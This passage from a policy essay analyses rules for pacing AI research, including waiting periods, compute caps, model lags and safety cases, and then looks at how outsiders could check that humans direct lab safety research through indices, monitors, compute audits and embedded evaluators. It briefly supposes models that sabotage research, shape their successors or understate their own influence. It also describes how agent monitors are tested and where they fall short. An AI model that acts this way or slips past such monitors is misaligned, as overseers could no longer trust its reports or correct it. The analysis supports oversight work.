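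Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, but they used the same forecasting model, so their estimate isn't independent support.

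Amodei's wording covers work that makes future models more capable, so safety research seems free to use the new model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait also exempts safety research, so a new model can direct it from the first day. Without the exemption, safety researchers would work with an older model they understand better, but they would lose their best tool for finding faults in the new one. A narrower exemption could let the new model run safety experiments during the wait but not judge the results.

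The wait also wouldn't prevent the extreme case Amodei fears. On day 91, a lab could let the model build its successor with nobody involved.

### A cap on computing power for capabilities research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a lab's computing power that goes to capabilities research. The rule would apply all the time, whatever models the lab had, and an outside auditor would check the lab's reports. They illustrate it with an imaginary lab:

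| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1% or 2% serves customers but also produces training data, so it counts towards the cap.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid self-improvement by about a year. They published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail, but simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. A cut from 64% to 15% would leave capabilities research with less than a quarter of its chips, which on Parrack's curve would roughly halve its speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a lab's computing power quadruples every year. After one year, 15% of the lab's computing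 power would be almost as much as 64% was at the start, so the cap would set capabilities research back by about a year of computing growth without stopping that growth.

Safety research is exempt, so a lab could automate all of it. In the example, safety research's share of computing power almost triples. If the lab hired no more reviewers, each result might get about a third as much attention as before. But new models would arrive about half as often, so people would have about twice as long to study each one.

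The exemption is narrow because Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities toward the 15%, even if it also improves safety. In the deception project, building a test for lies would be exempt, but a training method that made the model both more honest and more useful would have to share the 15% with other capabilities work. This strict definition keeps labs from exempting capabilities work by calling it safety work, but it also discourages some of the safety work that labs now have the best commercial reasons to do.

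A lab could instead get extra computing power for safety research by taking it from customers rather than from capabilities research. In the work on allocating computing power mentioned earlier, Gan finds that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. That is within a percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. But the model assumes that more chips produce more safety knowledge. If safety research is short of human judgement, taking chips from customers would help much less, because reviewers would get no extra time.

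The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter version that sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. This would make it hard to hide capabilities work in that share and would let outside researchers check conclusions that the lab's own reviewers had overlooked or rushed.

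### Limits on the models used for research

Another kind of rule limits the capability of the models a lab may use for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two versions. Under a lag, labs may use only models that are at least a set number of months old. Under a freeze, they may not use any model above a fixed level of capability.

The AI Futures Project suggests a lag of perhaps nine months. In the earlier example, where each model makes research 20% faster, this would keep researchers about two models behind, so their work would take about 45% longer. A freeze would end the loop of self-improvement. Labs could still build better models with more chips and new ideas, but those models wouldn't speed up the next round of research.

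A compute cap works immediately, while a lag or freeze has more long-term benefits. elifland and romeo rate caps as similar to or slightly better than a lag or freeze, and would ideally combine a cap with one of them. They think the options are close enough that the choice depends on which is politically easier. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block the internal use of risky models.

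A freeze would greatly help human judgement in the long term, because what reviewers learn about an agent's mistakes wouldn't go out of date with every new model. They could study the same model for years and learn where they can safely stop checking. A freeze would also delay labs' use of models that could sabotage research or shape their successors to share their aims.

If a freeze also covered safety research, the lab would be studying ever stronger models with the same tools. If it covered only internal use, customers could have a better research assistant than the lab's own researchers have. A foreign lab not covered by the law could buy access and use the model for its own capabilities research. Extending the freeze to sales would prevent this but cost the lab far more.

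### Approval that depends on a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Amodei's fifth principle points towards a rule that would require one. When a model reached a certain level of ability, the lab would have to make its case before training or using the model further. A lab with a convincing case could go as fast as it liked.

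Under the AI Futures Project's version, outside assessors would cap the existential risk each company could create, for example at 1% per month. If four companies each used their full allowance for a year, and the risks were independent, the combined chance of an existential catastrophe would be about 38%.

No one can predict how much delay such a rule would cause, because that depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Bringing it down to the limit would take about 17 months, even with every chip devoted to safety. If safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for all of development before a rival might take the lead.

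The AI Futures Project considers this the best system in principle but not the right one for now. Lifland writes that the science of risk assessment is so immature that regulators would have to make contested judgement calls. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

This rule could increase the disadvantage of keeping humans in charge of safety research. Approval would depend on that research, so any delay in it would also delay the lab's models. In the deception project, a lab that relied on people would have its evidence about a month later than a fully automated lab, and its next training run might start a month later too. The regulator could solve this by rejecting evidence that no person had properly judged. All labs would then have to wait for their reviewers,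 so a lab would gain nothing by automating that part of the work.

### Time for people to do the judging

The other rules could reduce how far a lab falls behind by keeping humans in charge, though they wouldn't require it to do so. The effect is clearest for a lab that wants its people to study each new model for four months before using it in capabilities research. Without a law, the lab falls up to four months behind a rival that uses its model immediately. With a mandatory 90-day wait, the rival has to wait three months too, so the lab falls at most one month behind.

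A shorter delay makes it easier for a lab to justify keeping its human reviewers. Under the conditions in the two-lab race model, if both labs keep people in charge, a four-month delay is worth accepting only if automation would cut the chance of a good outcome by at least 13%. For a one-month delay, the threshold is about 4%.

Rules can also help a lab that holds each release until people have studied the model. In the earlier example, the lab could build a model every three months, but its people needed four months to study each one. The table shows how slower capabilities research changes this, assuming again that each new model makes research 20% faster.

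| Rule | Time between models | Effect on a four-month human study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | Falls another month behind with each model |
| 90-day wait | About 3.5 months | Falls about half a month behind with each model |
| Nine-month lag | About 4.4 months | Just keeps up |
| 15% cap | About 6 months | Finishes about two months early |

With the cap, a lab could have people study every model and still release each one as early as a fully automated rival would. The policy of human study would be much more stable, since dropping it would not speed up releases. But the cap would not stop managers from cutting the reviewers' jobs to save money, or from giving the spare two months to AI agents. Faster models could also shorten the time people have for study again, so a regulator might have to tighten the cap to preserve it.

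### Bills and laws

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The table adds the main state and European rules.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it covers inside a lab |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
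| MONITOR Act | Bill | Licences for advanced models, with approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal use, possible limits on the pace of development, and human oversight |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries of their assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53, which legislators used as a model when they amended it |
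| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Risk assessment during development, with the ability to automate AI research as one source of risk |

A rule that applies only at release can miss the most important uses of a model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that labs use frontier models internally before releasing them, and that recent serious incidents involved unreleased models. A lab could obey a release rule while an unreleased model ran all its safety research. California's law covers internal use, but it mainly requires a lab to describe and follow its own approach. A lab that lets AI judge the results can publish that approach and keep doing so. The European code applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a lab never sells there.

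SB 53 could still support stricter rules. On the compute cap's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that labs include their compute reports in the safety frameworks the law already requires, so that misreporting would have legal consequences.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring human direction. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI, limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them. The center could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues conclude that the act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Whether it would protect human judgement depends on what counts as "meaningful" oversight. The standard could specify how much evidence a manager must examine, or it could be weak enough to accept a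 manager who approves two hundred conclusions a day.

The bill has backing from both parties, though Celeste Maloy is so far the only Republican to join the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. It would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a lab's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. The government's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but it is poorly suited to setting everyday standards of review.

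### Objections from both sides

Some critics doubt that the problem is serious enough to justify these rules. Fist, Khan and colleagues accept in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they find it less clear how much this will speed up capabilities. If slow experiments severely limit automated labs, a lab that keeps people in charge loses little speed and has less need of a law to protect it.

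Others object to how the rules would work. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that many of the available mechanisms are flawed. He still expects governments to try it, and wants people to develop better versions before politicians adopt a bad one. Critics also allege regulatory capture, a charge Axios was already expecting in June. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

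Slowing down can also create danger. Gan separates the risk of moving to a stronger model from the risk of having a dangerous model in use, which accumulates each month. If a model already in use carried a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each month, using it for an extra year would add about a 6% chance. A delay is worth that risk only if people use the time to make the current model or its successors safer. The objection that China would catch up also applies to all these rules, as does Parrack's reply.

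People who want stronger rules think these would gain too little time. Larsen and Dean say even the year gained from their cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to negotiate something more durable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. In September, Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The bill's effect would depend heavily on how it defines "self-improving", since a broad definition could cover the routine coding that models have done for years.

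Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Leicht objects that developers might have to resume in a worse position, which is a real danger for human direction of safety research. During a pause, a lab would lose nothing by having people judge its safety research, because no rival could move ahead. But if chips kept accumulating as they do in Gan's scenario, labs that resumed after a year would have four times as many as before. If they gave capabilities research its usual share of those chips, they could work about twice as fast as before the pause, and each month a lab spent waiting for reviewers would put it further behind.

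## How outsiders could check that humans are in charge

Anyone enforcing a law or agreement that requires humans to direct safety research has to find out what happens inside a lab. For each important safety project, they would want to know who chose it, who judged its result, how long that person took, how often reviewers overrule the AI, and whether the reviewers could have stopped the work.

### Signs of real human direction

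A signed approval proves only that someone signed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines oversight as understanding the research and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a reviewer who can't explain why a result is convincing isn't overseeing anything. Some records are much better evidence than others:

| What an outsider wants to know | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
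| Who chose the project | A manager's name on the plan | Early drafts, and the proposals people turned down |
| Who judged the result | A signed approval | The reviewer's own notes and answers to an auditor's questions |
| How long it took | Hours on a timesheet | A log of which transcripts the reviewer opened, and for how long |
| How often people overrule the AI | The approval rate | The reviewer's verdict, written before seeing the AI's |
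| Whether they could have stopped the work | A policy that gives them the power | The dates of decisions and training runs, and an unannounced drill |

Dates may be the easiest evidence to check. If the new training method in the deception project entered a training run on Monday and the reviewer approved it on Thursday, the reviewer had no real say in whether it was used, however carefully they read the results. An auditor could also run a drill in which a reviewer orders a project to stop, and time how long the agents keep working.

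Outsiders can learn little from how often people overrule the AI unless they also have some idea of how often it is wrong. Suppose reviewers at two labs each reject 2% of the agents' results. An auditor plants flawed results at both labs, and reviewers catch 80% of them at the first but only 10% at the second. If reviewers never reject sound work and catch real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, about 2.5% of results at the first lab are flawed and reviewers miss a fifth of those, while at the second lab 20% are flawed and reviewers miss nine in ten.

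An auditor would find it harder to establish who chose a project. A person who picks one of three proposals written by an agent has made a choice, but the agent has already excluded everything else. The auditor could count how many projects in a year began with an idea that no agent had suggested. The count would be rough, because researchers get many of their ideas while talking to a model.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen metrics, several of which would help here. It considers three relatively easy for companies to start with: how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and which actions agents may take without approval. A harder one is the share of AI-generated work that later proves defective, broken down by how closely people oversaw it. If work that people studied for a day is defective as often as work they skimmed, the extra study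 probably achieved little, unless they spent that time on the hardest cases.

The paper also suggests companies could report some sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps as averages for the whole industry. Averages would protect commercial secrets but would be of little use for enforcing an agreement. If one of four labs stopped reviewing its results, the others might see the average fall without knowing which lab was responsible.

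### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has published measurements of how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, according to the index for the first of these.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how the work was done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each task a level from AL0 to AL5.

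With a simple random sample of that size, chance would shift a figure of 26% by less than one percentage point. Rating mistakes are a bigger worry, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. If the rater wrongly marked one in ten human-led tasks as AI-led, a true AI-led share of 18% would appear as 26%.

Errors in Claude's ratings could make AI's role look smaller or larger than it is. When a researcher adopts a plan that Claude suggested in passing, the documents may record it as the researcher's decision. When two researchers settle a question over lunch, they leave no record for Claude to find, so the human role may be undercounted. A misaligned model might also understate its own influence. Nothing suggests that Claude has done so, but a check on AI's control of research shouldn't depend on the AI's honesty. Outside researchers could rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing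 Claude's ratings, then publish how often their ratings differed from Claude's.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the index could rise only slightly when AI takes over the work that matters most for human direction. Suppose 20 of the 378 specific kinds of task involve choosing safety projects, judging results or deciding what to do about them. If every kind counted equally, AI could take over all 20 and the index would rise by only about five points. Anthropic could make such a change visible by publishing the ratings for those tasks separately.

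### What the oversight figures count

Anthropic's figures on oversight mostly describe automatic monitoring. One system checks actions before the company's roughly 30,000 agents take them, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews actions afterward. According to 凤凰网, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

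People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and AI chooses which one. Reading 50 a week at half an hour each takes 25 hours, less than one full-time job. That may be enough to catch the worst incidents if the AI ranks them correctly. Picking ten of the 50 at random from the other flagged transcripts would help test the ranking. If a problem affected 1% of those transcripts, reviewers would have a 93% chance of seeing it within six months.

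Like a low rate of overruling, a low rate of blocked actions is ambiguous, because it could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful actions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests a controlled experiment in which researchers tell an AI system to sabotage the research process and count how many attempts the lab's monitors catch. METR has run adversarial tests of the internal monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

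But even a perfect monitor of this kind would reveal little about who directs the research. It checks for dangerous actions, and an agent that chooses a weak test for deception hasn't done anything obviously dangerous. The oversight figures are useful evidence of whether Anthropic can contain its agents, but not of whether people judge what the agents find.

### Verified compute disclosure

Outsiders can more easily check how a lab uses its chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that labs regularly report what they use their computing power for and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the reports and that the lab isn't using any they can't see. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing depends on these checks, including plans that never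 mention computing power. For example, a lab could break a waiting period by running its new model on hidden chips.

Larsen and Dean describe the procedure in four steps:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, with the time, the type of chip and the person responsible. For research jobs, the log also records the code, the data and any agent that started the job.
2. The lab converts its different chips into a common unit, estimates how many were idle, and uses AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else.
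3. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects chosen at random from those it has classed as non-capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample makes it risky for a lab to mislabel a lot of work. Projects that use more computing are more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing in the non-capabilities category actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

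Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version could withstand a lab with strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra safeguards could let auditors limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's computing power, a lab that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. Auditors could still confirm a cut in capabilities research from 64% to 15%. They would struggle to confirm that Anthropic, for example, had doubled its safety research, because that work took only about 6% of its research computing.

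Outsiders can learn almost nothing about human judgement from the totals. Reading transcripts takes so little computing that the published percentages might not change if an AI system replaced the human reviewers. A lab could therefore automate every judgement in its safety research and still file an accurate disclosure that looked the same as its last one.

The logs are more promising. They already mark some jobs as started by an agent, and a lab could add the names of the people who chose the project and judged its result. An auditor could then start from a training run, find the safety methods it used, and trace each one back to a decision. The auditor would learn from the log entry where to look and whom to ask, but not whether the named person had done more than start a job that an agent had planned.

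### Evaluators inside the lab

An auditor needs access to the lab to question those people. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development, such as the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend as much on the lab's procedures and controls as on the model. This is especially true of human direction, because nobody can tell from a model's answers who judged the research behind it.

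Bank supervision is the usual precedent for outside checks on AI labs. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they can demand records and order changes. Outside evaluators have no such powers at AI labs, which invite them and can decline to invite them again after a harsh report. Even legal powers don't guarantee a good result. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified problems but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them.

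Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. It recommends that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. "People direct our safety research" is too vague to check, so a lab could instead claim that "a person outside the project examined the original evidence before we used the method."

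Governments wouldn't have to employ all the evaluators themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on industries with more mature assurance systems and recommends not relying entirely on governments for technical expertise. A regulator could choose the auditor and guarantee its access by law, while a private organisation supplied the experts. The auditor would then have less reason to fear displeasing the lab.

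Anthropic has voluntarily let in outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. The company says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

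OpenAI's terms are narrower. Under agreements it signed on November 16 with the four groups in its pilot, METR will first assess the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

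OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

That condition would make it much harder to audit whether humans are directing the research. If a researcher told an evaluator that she had approved forty results last month without reading any of them, her statement would be some of the best evidence available, but OpenAI would have little reason to confirm it. The evaluator would then need logs that showed the same thing. Without them, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

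### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what deep access can achieve. Bot Mutiny reported that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR accepted no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. According to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic offered figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa considers these dates among the most useful information in the assessment, because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it.

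Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Not having that access would matter less in a study of whether humans direct the research, because most of the evidence is in records and people's memories.

The restrictions on publication were more damaging. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR freely published its main conclusions, including the rough doubling in the speed of progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

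Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR's own staff might have read the redacted material differently, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and the team did not fully agree. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could then examine the evidence without publishing it, though the public would still have to trust the committee's reading.

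METR was still able to contradict Anthropic after comparing the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

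Even limited access can expose mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it noticed that the company had counted a missing survey response as negative. Readers of the original report could not have known that the response was missing. METR also concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, although METR accepted the claim on other evidence.

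None of this work was designed to establish who directs Anthropic's safety research. An evaluator with the same access could find out, for each of the last 20 safety results that changed how the company trained a model, who chose the project, what the reviewer read and whether anyone objected. Anthropic would also have a weaker case for redacting these answers than for redacting a chart of training efficiency, because a rival could learn a lot from the chart but wouldn't speed up its research by learning how long a reviewer spent on each result.

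### Reports from staff

Evaluators may see a lab for a few months, while its staff are there every day. Staff revealed, for example, that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power. A reviewer whose manager tells them to approve results without reading them would need to be able to report it without losing their job.

California's SB 53 gives some of this protection. It bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. It might be hard to argue that a rushed review poses such a danger. But the law also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework promised that people would examine each important result, skipping that step would break the law, and an employee who reported it would have a much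 stronger legal position.

Reports from staff can be mistaken or malicious, so they work best as leads for an auditor with access to the logs. They also become less reliable as a lab automates. If a lab removes all its reviewers, none are left to report it. Even if a review team only shrinks from forty people to four, there are fewer witnesses, and managers can more easily guess who talked.

### Checks across borders

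Computing power is easier to audit than human judgement because it is physical. Chips fill buildings and use electricity, and the jobs in a lab's logs have to roughly match its chips' total capacity. Human judgement may leave only a few pages of notes, which an AI agent could have faked, so an auditor has to question the people involved and decide whether to believe them.

Countries that distrust each other would find such checks very difficult. METR has worked with five American companies, and its home page lists ties to official bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union, but none in China. A Chinese lab would have little reason to let METR's staff question its researchers, and American labs would be at least as reluctant to admit Chinese evaluators. Anthropic was unwilling to let even its American competitors see much of the evidence METR had relied on.

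As a compromise, each country could use its own auditors but let the other choose which decisions they examine. Chinese officials might pick 30 entries at random from a numbered list of an American lab's safety decisions, and the American auditor would report only how many had passed. The Chinese side would learn nothing about the research, but it could not tell whether the auditor was telling the truth or whether the list was complete.

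An agreement about computing power would need less trust, though inspectors would still have to find hidden chips and distinguish capabilities research from other work. Disclosures every two weeks could also reveal cheating sooner than an eleven-week assessment. That assessment would be too slow for the harsher of the earlier examples, where labs had two months to catch a cheat. The two governments could therefore cap the share of computing power used for capabilities research and leave each country to check its own reviewers. If the cap slowed new models enough for people to study each one before the next arrived, a lab would gain little speed by automating its judgements, and a foreign government would have less reason to worry that it had done so.
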